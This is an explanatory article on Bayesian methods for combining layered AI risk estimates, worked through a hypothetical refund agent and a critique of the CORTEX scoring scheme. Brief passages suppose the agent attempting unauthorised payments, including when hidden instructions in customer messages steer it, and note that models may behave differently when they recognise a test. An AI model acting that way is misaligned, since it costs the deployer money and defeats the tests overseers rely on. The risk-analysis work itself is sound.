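# Bayesian aggregation of layered risk assessments for AI systems

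## Risk layers, probabilities and Bayes' rule

Organisations that deploy an AI system usually estimate its risk in separate parts, called layers. They estimate how often the system attempts something harmful and how often each safeguard misses the attempt, and they gather evidence from benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), red teams (people who try to make the system fail) and audits. Bayesian aggregation is a set of methods for combining these layers into one risk estimate with a stated range of uncertainty. It is based on Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem about how a probability should change given new evidence.

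The practice of splitting a risk into parts is older than AI. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated the probability of a catastrophic nuclear plant failure by breaking it into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a review that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found no consensus on good practice for AI. However, the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act already asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods.

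ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards are based, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies this definition to AI. A wrongly paid refund of $30 may be as likely as one of $30,000, but the larger refund is a much greater risk. A capability test alone cannot establish either the probability or the severity of harm. A high benchmark score shows what a system could do, but the likelihood of harm also depends on who uses the system, for what purpose, and with which safeguards.

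In a hypothetical example, a retailer lets an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) issue refunds to customers. The agent attempts an unauthorised payment in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. An automated filter checks each payment and misses 10% of the unauthorised ones. A human reviewer then checks the payments that pass the filter and misses 20% of the unauthorised ones among them. The harm is always one unauthorised payment, so only its likelihood needs to be calculated.

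### Three things called a layer

The filter and the reviewer are barriers, meaning safeguards that must all fail before harm occurs. In a million tasks, the agent attempts 1,000 harmful payments, the filter lets 100 of them through, and the reviewer misses 20 of those. The retailer therefore loses money in 20 tasks out of a million, or 1 in 50,000, which is the product of the three rates. The reviewer's 20% is the miss rate among payments that got past the filter, so multiplying the rates doesn't require assuming that the filter and reviewer fail independently. If the retailer had instead measured the reviewer on a random sample of harmful payments, the product could be too low, because a payment that gets past software may also be harder for a person to spot.

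An audit is a different sort of layer because it provides evidence about the system rather than stopping payments. Suppose 1 in 10 agents of this type has a serious flaw in the way it checks customers' claims, and auditors flag 80% of flawed agents and 20% of sound ones. Among 100 such agents, they would flag 8 of the 10 flawed ones and 18 of the 90 sound ones. A flagged agent is therefore flawed with probability 8/26, or about 31%. Multiplying 10% by 80% would wrongly give 8%, and averaging them would wrongly give 45%. The probability rises from 10% to 31% because auditors are four times as likely to flag a flawed agent as a sound one. Another assessment could raise or lower this figure, whereas another working barrier can only lower the probability of harm or leave it unchanged.

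"Layer" can also mean a component of a composite score. Suppose the retailer's risk office rates the agent from 1 to 5 on severity (4), likelihood (2) and difficulty of detection (3), and weights the ratings at 50%, 30% and 20%. The weighted sum is 3.2. This gives the agent priority over a system that scores 2.5, but it does not mean a 64% chance of harm. If the agent's attempts became ten times as frequent and its likelihood rating rose by one step, the expected number of losses would grow tenfold, but the score would rise only to 3.5. Such ratings are common. The UK's National Risk Register plots rated impact against rated likelihood, as Touzet and colleagues describe, and engineers who use failure mode, effects and criticality analysis combine ratings of severity, occurrence and detection into a "risk priority number". CORTEX, a scoring scheme for AI risk, also has layers in this sense.

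Treating a clean audit as a third barrier with a 20% miss rate would multiply the estimate by 0.2, reducing it from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 250,000, even though the auditors had not intercepted any payments.

### The filter before and after a test

So far we have treated the filter's 10% miss rate as known, but in practice the retailer has to estimate it. Suppose its safety team, from experience with similar filters, expects a miss rate of about 10% but would not be very surprised by 3% or 20%. The team can express this belief as a probability distribution over possible miss rates. This distribution is called the prior because the team holds it before seeing the current data.

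The Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is the usual choice for an unknown probability p. Its density at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). Beta(2, 18) has a mean of 2/20, or 10%, with 95% of its weight between about 1.3% and 26%. Beta(200, 1800) has the same mean, but 95% of its weight is between roughly 9% and 11%, so it would suit a team with a long record of the same filter.

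Now the team plants 50 harmful payments in the filter's input, and the filter misses 1. The likelihood is the probability of that result at each possible miss rate p, which is 50 × p × (1−p)^49. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood at each value of p, then rescales the results so that the total probability is 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution that describes what the team should believe about the miss rate after the test. Here is the calculation at four sample points.

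| Possible miss rate | Height of prior, Beta(2, 18) | Probability of 1 miss in 50 | Height of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9 | 37% | 16.6 |
| 5% | 7.1 | 20% | 13.3 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 2.9% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.02% | below 0.01 |

Before the test, a miss rate of 10% was slightly more plausible than one of 2%. After the test, 2% is about eleven times as plausible as 10%, because a filter that misses one payment in ten would rarely miss only one of 50.

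The team can multiply the prior and the likelihood as formulas instead of point by point. The prior is proportional to p × (1−p)^17 and the likelihood to p × (1−p)^49, so their product is proportional to p² × (1−p)^66, which is the curve of Beta(3, 67). The mean has fallen from 10% to 3/70, or 4.3%. In general, r misses in n trials turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a+r, b+n−r). *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same update to language-model systems, with r as the number of runs in which a system shows some behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request.

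The counts add because every miss contributes one factor of p and every catch one factor of 1−p, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. The prior thus acts like an imaginary earlier record of 2 misses and 18 catches, to which the test adds 1 miss and 49 catches. The order of the data therefore does not matter. If the team had planted 20 payments one day and 30 the next, it would still have ended at Beta(3, 67), whichever day the miss occurred. The prior, which comes from judgement, supplies 20 of the 70 counts, so the posterior mean is an average of the prior's 10% and the test's 2%, with weights of 20 and 50.

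Nuclear engineers have long worked on the same problem. A standby pump and a payment filter both sit idle until needed, so the quantity to estimate for each is its probability of failure on demand. *Properties of parameter estimation techniques for a beta-binomial failure model*, a technical report on nuclear plant safety, compares five ways of fitting a Beta prior to records of such failures. Atwood, LaChance and colleagues (2003) wrote the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

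The posterior is easier to use with a range than with its mean alone. A 95% credible interval contains the unknown rate with a posterior probability of 95%; for Beta(3, 67) it runs from about 0.9% to 10.1%. The more familiar textbook error bar relies on the central limit theorem (averages of large samples follow a bell curve) and works poorly here. For 1 miss in 50 it gives 2% plus or minus 3.9 points, which includes negative miss rates. For no misses in 50 it has zero width, which wrongly implies that the filter is certain to be perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets with known true rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 test questions, the nominal 95% error bars contained it only 92.5% of the time.

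Bayesian intervals did well in those simulations, but so did the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula that needs no prior. For 1 miss in 50, it gives about 0.4% to 10.5%, close to the Bayesian range. Small samples alone are therefore a weak argument for Bayesian methods. The argument is stronger when the assessor has knowledge from outside the test, or when the quantity being estimated is more complicated than a single proportion.

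### Uncertain rates and chance outcomes

The filter test involves two kinds of uncertainty. The team does not know the miss rate, and further testing would reduce this epistemic uncertainty. Even if the team knew the rate exactly, it could not predict how many of the next 50 harmful payments the filter would miss, because outcomes vary at any given rate. This is aleatory uncertainty. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether more data can reduce them.

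A language model's behaviour can vary by chance between runs of the same prompt. Kher and colleagues therefore give each prompt its own unknown rate and run it several times. One run per prompt can't show whether the system would do the same thing nearly always or half the time.

Treating the miss rate as known rather than uncertain changes the forecast. If the rate were known to be 3/70, the probability of no miss in the next 50 harmful payments would be (67/70)^50, or about 11%. Under the posterior Beta(3, 67), which allows for rates well below and well above 3/70, it is about 19%. The expected number of misses is 2.1 in both cases, but the standard deviation grows from 1.4 to 1.9. Using only the posterior mean therefore understates the probability of both no misses and many misses.

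The difference does not matter for a single payment, because the probability that the filter misses the next harmful one is 3/70 whether the rate is known or uncertain with that mean. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) makes the same point about a coin that may or may not be fair: for someone interested in one toss, doubt about the coin and the chance of the toss combine into a single uncertainty. *It's all in your head* (2026) treats both kinds of uncertainty as a person's degree of belief, based on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. If someone regards repeated runs as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and knows nothing about them except their chance, the probability they assign to the next outcome must equal that chance. The philosophical dispute does not affect the filter calculation, but the retailer needs to keep the two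 kinds of uncertainty apart when it forecasts more than one payment and when it decides whether more testing is worth the money.

### Independence and conditional independence

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. They are conditionally independent given some fact if this holds once that fact is known.

Suppose two colleagues commute on the same train, which runs late one day in ten. On those days each has an 80% chance of being late for work, and on other days 5%, for unrelated personal reasons. Over all days, each is late 12.5% of the time. If one is late, the probability that the other is late too rises to 53%, because the train was probably late. Once we know whether the train was late, one colleague's lateness no longer changes the probability that the other is late, so their arrivals are independent given the state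 of the train, but not otherwise.

The planted payments are related to the filter's miss rate in the same way. Under the prior Beta(2, 18), a miss on the first payment would raise the expected miss rate, and so the probability of a miss on the second, from 10% to 3/21, or about 14%. Each result is informative about the others because the rate is unknown. The update only requires the results to be independent given the rate, so that their probabilities multiply and the counts add. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) states the same assumption for benchmark questions, that given the model's true ability, the likelihood of a set of answers is the product of the likelihoods of the individual answers.

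The assumption can fail when trials resemble one another or when attackers learn. If ten of the 50 planted payments were variations on one trick, the filter would tend to catch all ten or miss all ten, so they would carry less information than ten separate trials. Bowyer and colleagues studied benchmarks in which several questions concern the same passage of text, and found that methods which ignore this clustering give misleading intervals. Touzet and colleagues use the example of phishing, where an attacker can learn from a hundred failed attempts how to design the next one. Customers who try to talk the refund agent into a payment may likewise learn which stories get past the filter, so that the miss rate in the second month differs from the rate the team measured in the first.

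### Why AI risk assessment turns to Bayes

With a million recorded payments, the retailer could count losses and would hardly need a prior. AI risk assessors seldom have that much data. *RiskLens* (2026), a system that matches new AI products with past failures, draws on 2,034 recorded incidents and 10,443 products. A list of incidents does not show how many tasks each product performed without trouble, so it cannot give a failure rate. Data on some harms is even scarcer. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds little or no data on cyber incidents in which attackers used AI. It proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and their dependencies with probabilities attached, partly because analysts already use them in other fields short of data, such as the chemical industry and shipping.

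The classical view of probability as a long-run frequency helps little here, because a system that went live last month has not run long enough to establish one, and its developer may replace it before it has. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that frequencies cannot describe lack of knowledge, and recommends probabilities that express an assessor's knowledge and change with new information. Bayes' rule is the procedure for updating them.

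Assessors also have to combine different kinds of evidence. Jackson and colleagues sort it into experiments, historical records and expert judgement, and find weaknesses in each. Benchmarks are better at showing that a capability exists than at showing how often its use will cause harm, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Incidents are reported selectively, and the reports often leave out what the AI system contributed. Experts are expensive to consult and prone to bias, and they judge poorly without data to calibrate on. In practice, assessors already combine these sources. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for instance, starts from historical base rates, the frequencies with which comparable events occurred in the past, and has domain experts review the resulting estimates. A Bayesian calculation expresses judgement as the prior and brings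 in data through the likelihood, so a critic can dispute either one separately.

Bayes' rule does not supply the likelihood for each source. The likelihood was easy to find for the filter test because a planted payment resembles a real one, so the binomial formula applies. It is much harder to say how probable a given red-team report would be if the agent were dangerous, and how probable if it were not. Jackson and colleagues still list how to combine the three kinds of evidence in a principled way among the open problems.

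Some assessors think precise distributions overstate what is known in this situation. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, prefer coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, for novel or very rare events. Their preference is reasonable where nobody can defend the shape of a prior. But a wide prior can be as vague as a band, and Bayes' rule provides a way to narrow it. In the filter's case, 50 planted payments lowered the upper end of the range from 26% to 10%, whereas a band has no rule for how far to move it after one miss.

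## CORTEX, a layered score with a step called Bayesian

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a composite score between 0 and 1 for each of 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities, such as leaks of personal data, poisoned training data and discriminatory outcomes. They build the score in five layers and call the last one Bayesian risk aggregation. The paper is a preprint from August 2025, and no journal version seems to exist.

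CORTEX responds to a real gap: neither the EU AI Act nor the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST can rank one technical weakness above another. The Act sorts systems into a few broad risk classes, and the NIST framework has no scoring method. Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that companies rely heavily on subjective judgement to assess AI risk. A formula with published weights at least lets a second assessor repeat the calculation.

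### How the score is built

The first layer rates each vulnerability group from 0 to 5 on likelihood and on impact. Likelihood depends on how often the failure appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Impact reflects a judgement about the severity of the harm, the people exposed to it and the laws it might break. Dividing both ratings by 5 gives L and I, which lie between 0 and 1, and these go into the formula

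U = 1 − exp(−k × L × I)

where k controls how steeply U rises. Muhammad and colleagues use k = 3 in their calculations.

The next three layers add five modifiers, also between 0 and 1, that describe the setting the system operates in. The final score is a weighted sum of U and the modifiers, with weights that add up to 1. The table shows the calculation for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a refund claim. Its likelihood rating is 5 and its impact rating is 4, so L × I is 0.8. The modifiers are the paper's values for a general-purpose assistant open to the public.

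| Component | What it rates | Value | Default weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | Likelihood and impact | 0.909 | 0.35 | 0.318 |
| C, context | Sensitivity of the setting and the people affected | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| G, governance | Level of regulation and oversight | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| T, technical surface | Exposure to attack, drift and similar faults | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
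| E, environment | Public access and reach | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 |
| R, residual risk | Risk left after safeguards | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| Score | | | | 0.756 |

Scores of at least 0.85 are Critical, at least 0.70 High, at least 0.50 Moderate and at least 0.30 Low, and anything lower is Minimal. Prompt injection is therefore a High risk. With the same modifiers, 14 of the 29 groups are High, 13 are Moderate and 2 are Low.

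### What the weighted sum does to a risk

The five modifiers contribute 0.4375 to every score in that list, whatever the vulnerability. A group with zero likelihood scores 0.438, and a group with the highest possible ratings scores only 0.770. A general-purpose assistant therefore cannot be rated Critical or Minimal. The authors also suggest modifiers for other kinds of system. With the lowest set, which is for an internal research model that runs only in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), every score is at least 0.358.

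If risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, a harm that cannot happen should carry no risk, which is true of a product but not of a sum. With the suggested modifiers for facial recognition in public surveillance, a vulnerability with zero likelihood scores 0.595. Reinforcement misalignment, in which a model learns to pursue the wrong objective, also scores 0.595 in the general-purpose assistant, with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5. The tie depends on the weights. With the other weights rescaled in proportion, misalignment would rank higher if U had a weight of 0.40 (0.584 against 0.549), and the zero-likelihood vulnerability would rank higher if U had a weight of 0.30 (0.641 against 0.607).

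Safeguards also have little influence on the score. Suppose the retailer scores its refund agent for prompt injection with the values in the table, then adds the human reviewer. If this lowers R from 0.60 to 0.40, the bottom of the default range, the score falls from 0.756 to 0.726 and the risk remains High. Yet the reviewer reduces the expected number of unauthorised payments from 100 to 20 per million tasks. Even with R at zero, meaning the safeguards leave no risk, the score would be 0.666.

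Muhammad and colleagues chose the exponential curve to express risk aversion and to make the worst combinations of likelihood and impact stand out. But the curve flattens at the top of the scale, which makes those combinations harder to tell apart. Raising L × I from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.25 to U, whereas raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 adds only 0.04. They recommend a larger k to amplify high risks more, but with k = 5 the rise from 0.8 to 1.0 adds only about 0.01. Economists use curves of this shape to describe risk aversion over gains, but applied to harm, the curve rates a gamble as better than a certain outcome with the same average L × I. A certain L × I of 0.5 gives U = 0.78, while an even chance of 0 or 1 gives an average of 0.48.

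The governance modifier, G, has a similar problem of direction. It is higher for an organisation with externally audited AI management than for one that has only documented its processes, so improving governance can raise an organisation's risk score. Moving G from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.015. The retailer would be penalised for hiring an auditor even if G were treated as a sign of high stakes, on the grounds that regulators tend to supervise dangerous uses most closely. The context modifier also already covers the stakes.

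### What the fifth layer calculates

The fifth layer replaces the fixed inputs with ranges. Muhammad and colleagues demonstrated this on ten of the groups, letting likelihood and impact vary by up to 10% on either side of their ratings. Each modifier follows a bell curve around its assigned value, with a standard deviation between 0.02 (for G) and 0.05 (for T). A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for every input, calculates the score and repeats the process 1,000 times to produce a distribution of scores. For prompt injection, the median score was 0.7548 and the standard deviation 0.0120.

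The fifth layer propagates assumed uncertainty, meaning that it calculates how much the score would vary if the inputs varied as the authors suppose. No part of this applies Bayes' rule, because a Bayesian update needs data and a likelihood, and the layer has neither. The authors may have chosen the name because their ranges express judgement as probability distributions, as a prior does. Statisticians often use simulation in Bayesian work to calculate a posterior that has no convenient formula, but the simulation here doesn't update a prior to a posterior.

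If the retailer's team drew 10,000 values from its prior for the payment filter's miss rate, about 95% of them would fall between 1.3% and 26%. Ten million draws would give the same range more precisely. Only the results from the 50 planted payments narrowed it. CORTEX has no input for those results. Its likelihood rating comes from a public database and is the same for every system, and the filter's performance could affect the score only if someone chose a different R.

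Because the score is a sum, we can calculate most of its simulated spread by hand. Each modifier contributes its standard deviation multiplied by its weight: 0.0045 for C, 0.003 for G, 0.005 for T, 0.003 for E and 0.006 for R. If the inputs are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers, which is 0.010. The reported standard deviations for the ten groups lie between 0.011 and 0.015. Most of what the authors call volatility is therefore the spread they assigned to the modifiers, and doubling all the assumed standard deviations and ranges would roughly double the volatility.

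### How to read P50 and P90

CORTEX summarises each simulation by its 50th and 90th percentiles, P50 and P90. For prompt injection, half of the simulated scores were at or below 0.7548 and 90% were at or below 0.7706. Muhammad and colleagues describe P90 as a guide to tail risk, the plausible worst case. However, P90 is a percentile of scores, so it does not imply a 10% chance of a serious failure or show how much money a failure would cost. It also isn't a credible interval for the true score, because there is no observable "true score" for the data to describe.

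P90 also depends on CORTEX's unexamined assumption that the five modifiers are independent. Under this assumption, a high value of one tends to offset a low value of another. If the modifiers were perfectly correlated, their contributions would add directly and produce a standard deviation of about 0.022 instead of 0.010. The P90 for prompt injection would rise from 0.771 to about 0.784.

Some dependence among the modifiers is likely. In CORTEX's table of suggested values, all five are low for the sandbox model, higher for the general-purpose assistant, and higher again for a recruitment algorithm. An assessor who is unsure how to classify a system is therefore unsure about all five at once. Reclassifying the assistant as a recruitment tool would raise its prompt injection score from 0.756 to 0.848, just short of Critical. That increase is about nine times the standard deviation that the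 modifiers produce in the simulation, so the reported range effectively leaves out uncertainty about classification.

The ranges for likelihood and impact are narrow too. An impact rating of 4 varies only between 3.6 and 4.4, so the simulation leaves out the possibility that another assessor might have chosen 3. With an impact of 3, prompt injection would score 0.730, about two standard deviations below the median. A rating of 0 has no range at all, because 10% of zero is zero. Feedback loop abuse and overtrust caused by a system's interface both have a likelihood rating of 0, so neither can occur in any run of the simulation, even though the paper lists three recorded incidents of the first and two of the second. Estimating a rate from so few cases, in databases that miss many incidents, depends on the choice of prior.

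### Results that do not follow from the formula

Some of the reported findings conflict with the equation. Muhammad and colleagues define R as the risk that remains after safeguards, so a higher R means weaker protection. Yet when discussing missing audit trails, they write that lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score by 0.02 to 0.03 in many runs. R has a weight of 0.15, so under the equation the score should fall by 0.0075. They appear to treat R here as the strength of the safeguards, since elsewhere in the same discussion they associate low values with weak logging. Even with the sign reversed, the equation would produce a change only about a third as large as they report.

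CORTEX also describes each vulnerability as sensitive to particular modifiers. It says prompt injection responds most to technical exposure and context. Its summary table lists discriminatory outcomes as insensitive to modifiers, although an earlier passage calls them most sensitive to context and governance. Neither pattern is possible under a weighted sum with common weights, because increasing C by 0.05 adds 0.0075 to every group's score and increasing T by the same amount adds 0.005. Different sensitivities would require different weights for each group or a formula in which the modifiers multiply the likelihood.

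The simulated figures raise further doubts:

- Missing audit trails and failures to escalate a case to a human have identical ratings and modifiers, so they should have the same distribution of scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.012. The reported values are 0.0113 and 0.0150, a difference much too large to be chance in samples of 1,000.
- For the two groups with zero likelihood, only the modifiers vary, and the median should be 0.4375. The reported medians are 0.4413 and 0.4417, again too far away for sampling error.
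- Feedback loop abuse is "highly volatile" and Moderate in the summary table. In the results it is Low, with the second-smallest standard deviation of the ten groups.

The input data are also inconsistent. The CORTEX paper reports assigning each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of the 29 groups, but the listed group counts add up to 624. Perhaps it left out incidents that did not fit or lacked detail, though it does not mention doing so. Under the paper's rule, groups in the top quarter for frequency receive a likelihood of 5. That should apply to about seven groups, but only three have this rating. Leaks of personal data rank fourth by number of incidents and received a 4. With a 5, their score would rise from 0.756 to 0.770, equal to the highest in the table.

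These errors don't affect the basic formula, which reproduces the published composite scores. But because of them, an assessor should recalculate the simulation before relying on it and disregard the advice about which modifier matters most for each vulnerability.

### Uses of the score, and what a posterior would require

Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Incident databases suffer from underreporting and from geographic and sectoral bias, and the impact ratings depend heavily on expert judgement. A single number, R, represents all safeguards. They have not standardised the scores for different sectors or carried errors in data labelling and in the subjective modifier values through the calculation. This last limitation is important because the fifth layer is meant to account for uncertain inputs. They describe CORTEX as a scaffold for later work.

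The score is still useful for triage. A team with 29 possible problems and time to investigate five can start at the top of the list and record why each item is there. Within one deployment the modifiers are the same for all groups, so the ranking is the same as ranking by likelihood times impact. It has many ties, with six groups scoring 0.756 and another six scoring 0.705. The modifiers matter when an organisation compares deployments, such as when deciding whether to audit the recruitment tool or the chatbot first. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, considers the grades from its own composite score, RiskRubric, useful for procurement and deployment decisions. A team using any such score can check whether reasonable changes in the weights alter the ranking.

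In a weighted sum, several good ratings can also offset one unacceptable weakness. The later framework in *Audit-as-code* (Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan, 2026) addresses this by adding "blockers", conditions that stop a release regardless of its overall score. A blocker might be a leak of personal data or too much residual risk under red-team attack. This is a sensible addition that does not require probabilities.

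To obtain a posterior, the retailer would need an unknown quantity that it could observe at least indirectly, such as the proportion of harmful payments that get past its safeguards. It would also need a prior for that quantity, relevant data, and a likelihood that relates the data to the quantity. This is easiest to try with the residual-risk modifier, R, if we redefine it as the safeguards' miss rate. The assumed bell curve, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.04, is then very close to Beta(89, 60). That prior represents as much confidence as a record of 149 trials with 89 misses, although nobody ran such trials.

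Suppose the retailer applies this prior to its filter, which missed 1 of 50 planted payments. The posterior is Beta(90, 109), so the expected miss rate falls from 60% to 45% and the prompt injection score from 0.756 to 0.734. But 45% is a poor description of a filter that caught 49 payments out of 50. A spread that looks harmless in a simulation can be an extremely strong assumption when used as a prior. This one counts as 149 imaginary trials, which outweigh the 50 real ones by three to one. One miss in 50 would be practically impossible at a miss rate of 60%, so the team should reject the assumed range instead of averaging it with the evidence.

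Updating R would still leave the retailer with a score. To get a probability of loss, the retailer would have to replace the weighted sum with a model of how the loss happens. *Cloud Enterprise Dynamic Risk Assessment (CEDRA)* does this for cloud computing. It combines severity ratings for known software flaws with reports of current threats in a dynamic Bayesian network, which assessors can update over time. Some events in the network require all their causes (an AND gate), while others require only one (an OR gate). The network outputs the probability that an attacker succeeds and the resulting financial loss. An organisation can compare both with what later happens. The refund agent would need an AND gate, because a loss requires an attempt and two misses.

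## Layers as steps and barriers: combining uncertain probabilities

A loss from the refund agent requires an attempt and two misses. Other harms can happen through any one of several routes. Risk models use one rule for required steps and another for alternative routes.

### Required steps and alternative routes

The probability that events A and B both occur is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The probability that A, B and C all occur is that product times the probability of C given A and B. If events are independent, the probability that all of them occur is the product of their individual probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

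For alternative routes, it is easier to start with the probability that they all fail. A route that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If the routes are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of these terms, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − ∏(1 − p), where ∏ means the product over all routes. When the success probabilities are small, this is close to their sum.

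Suppose a fraudster can ask the agent for a card refund or for store credit. The software check on refunds misses 30% of fraudulent requests, and the check on credit misses 40%. Modellers can combine these two probabilities in three ways, each represented by a different "gate" and each giving a different result.

| Gate | When it applies | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The fraud needs both requests to get through | 0.3 × 0.4 | 12% |
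| OR | Either request is enough, and the fraudster tries both | 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 | 58% |
| CHOICE | Either request is enough, but the fraudster can try only one and picks at random | (0.3 + 0.4) / 2 | 35% |

The OR rule gives the wrong answer if the routes share a step. Suppose one reviewer handles both requests, is absent on 20% of afternoons and catches every fraud when present. A fraudster who tries both routes in one afternoon has a 58% chance of passing at least one software check, so the probability of success is 0.2 × 58%, or 11.6%. Treating the routes as independent, with success rates of 6% and 8%, gives 13.5%. The modeller should combine the two software checks first, then count the reviewer once.

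### Noisy-OR gates and the leak

An ordinary OR gate treats each cause as certain to produce the effect. Few causes of an AI system's misbehaviour are that reliable. A noisy-OR gate gives each cause its own probability of producing the effect and assumes that the causes act independently. The effect then occurs with probability

1 − (1 − leak) × ∏(1 − p)

where the product covers only the causes that are present. The leak is the probability of the effect when none of the listed causes is present, so it stands for everything the modeller left out.

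Suppose 1 in 1,000 customer messages contains hidden instructions, and these cause the refund agent to attempt an unauthorised payment 30% of the time. In 1 in 200 tasks, the order record contradicts itself, and this causes an attempt 10% of the time. If both causes are present, the probability of an attempt is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%. Over all tasks, hidden instructions account for about 3 attempts in 10,000 and contradictory records for 5. Adding a leak of 2 in 10,000 gives the 1 in 1,000 used earlier.

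Setting the leak to zero would lower the attempt rate, and with it the expected losses, by a fifth. It would also assign zero probability to an attempt when neither cause is present. The retailer could not learn from the first such attempt it saw, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

The noisy-OR gate is popular because it needs few numbers. A full table for ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 entries, one for each combination, whereas a noisy-OR gate needs eleven probabilities, one for each cause plus a leak.

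A Bayesian network combines these pieces. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, with no loops. Each node has a table or formula for its probabilities given the nodes that point to it, and multiplying the relevant probabilities gives the probability of any complete set of outcomes. In the refund agent's network, hidden instructions and contradictory records point to "attempt" through a noisy-OR gate. "Attempt" points to "passes filter", which points to "loss".

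Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Omitting the arrow from hidden instructions to the reviewer's decision means assuming that the reviewer is equally likely to miss a payment that passed the filter, whatever caused it. If hidden instructions also lead the agent to write a persuasive note to the reviewer, the network needs that arrow.

An assessor can also use the network to reason from effect to cause. If the agent has attempted an unauthorised payment, there is about a 30% probability that the message contained hidden instructions and about a 50% probability that the record was contradictory. In about 20% of such cases neither was present, so a retailer investigating attempts should expect to find some that its model does not explain.

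### The refund agent with three uncertain rates

The retailer has only estimates of its three rates. Suppose its priors are Beta(1, 999) for the attempt rate, Beta(2, 18) for the filter's miss rate and Beta(2, 8) for the reviewer's miss rate among payments that pass the filter. Their means are 0.1%, 10% and 20%. If the retailer's beliefs about the three rates are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, which is 20 losses per million tasks.

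To calculate the spread, we need the mean of each rate's square, which for Beta(a, b) is a(a+1) / ((a+b)(a+b+1)). Under the same independence assumption, these means also multiply, and for the priors their product is 1.56 × 10⁻⁹. Subtracting the square of the overall mean, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, leaves a variance of 1.16 × 10⁻⁹. The standard deviation is therefore 3.4 in 100,000, which exceeds the mean because the distribution has a long upper tail. The 95% credible interval runs from about 0.2 to 110 losses per million tasks.

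The retailer has already tested its filter and found 1 miss in 50. It now tests the other two layers separately. It checks 5,000 tasks and finds 4 attempts, and it gives the reviewer 20 harmful payments that passed the filter.

| Layer | Prior | Result of test | Posterior | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Beta(1, 999) | 4 in 5,000 | Beta(5, 5995) | 0.10% | 0.083% |
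| Filter | Beta(2, 18) | 1 miss in 50 | Beta(3, 67) | 10% | 4.3% |
| Reviewer | Beta(2, 8) | 3 misses in 20 | Beta(5, 25) | 20% | 16.7% |
| Losses per million tasks | | | | 20 | 6.0 |

The standard deviation falls from 34 to 5.4 in a million, and the 95% credible interval narrows to roughly 0.6 to 20 in a million. Multiplying the upper ends of the three separate 95% intervals would give about 55 in a million, but the harm rate would be that high only if all three rates were unusually high at once. The posterior probability that it exceeds 55 in a million is less than 0.1%.

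Testing layers separately takes fewer trials than measuring the harm rate directly. A Beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the posterior harm rate would correspond to a direct record of about 1.2 losses in 200,000 tasks. The retailer reached this precision with 5,000 tasks and 70 test payments. This reduction depends on the test payments resembling real ones and on the layers combining as the model assumes.

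The priors also have more influence on the product than on any single layer. The test results alone would give 0.08% × 2% × 15%, or 2.4 losses in a million. The priors raise the attempt rate by 4%, the reviewer's miss rate by 11% and the filter's by 114%, which together multiply the estimate by about 2.5. With ten layers, a modest prior on each could affect the estimate much more than the data do. In this example, more filter tests would help most, because the standard deviation of the filter's miss rate is 56% of its mean, compared with 45% for the attempt rate and 40% for the reviewer's miss rate.

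### Separate tests and end-to-end counts

We could multiply the posterior means in the table because the three rates were still independent after the tests. The joint prior for the rates a, f and r is a product of one function of each. The likelihood of the attempt count depends only on a, that of the filter test only on f, and that of the reviewer test only on r. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by these likelihoods, so the posterior is also a product of one function of each rate. A bad result for the filter therefore doesn't change what the retailer should believe about the reviewer.

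Now suppose the retailer counts only final losses, and finds k in N tasks. The likelihood is proportional to (a × f × r)ᵏ × (1 − a × f × r)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. The first factor splits into powers of a, f and r, but the second does not. When a task ends without a loss, any of the layers could be the reason, so the retailer can estimate the product a × f × r but cannot tell from these counts alone how much each layer contributed.

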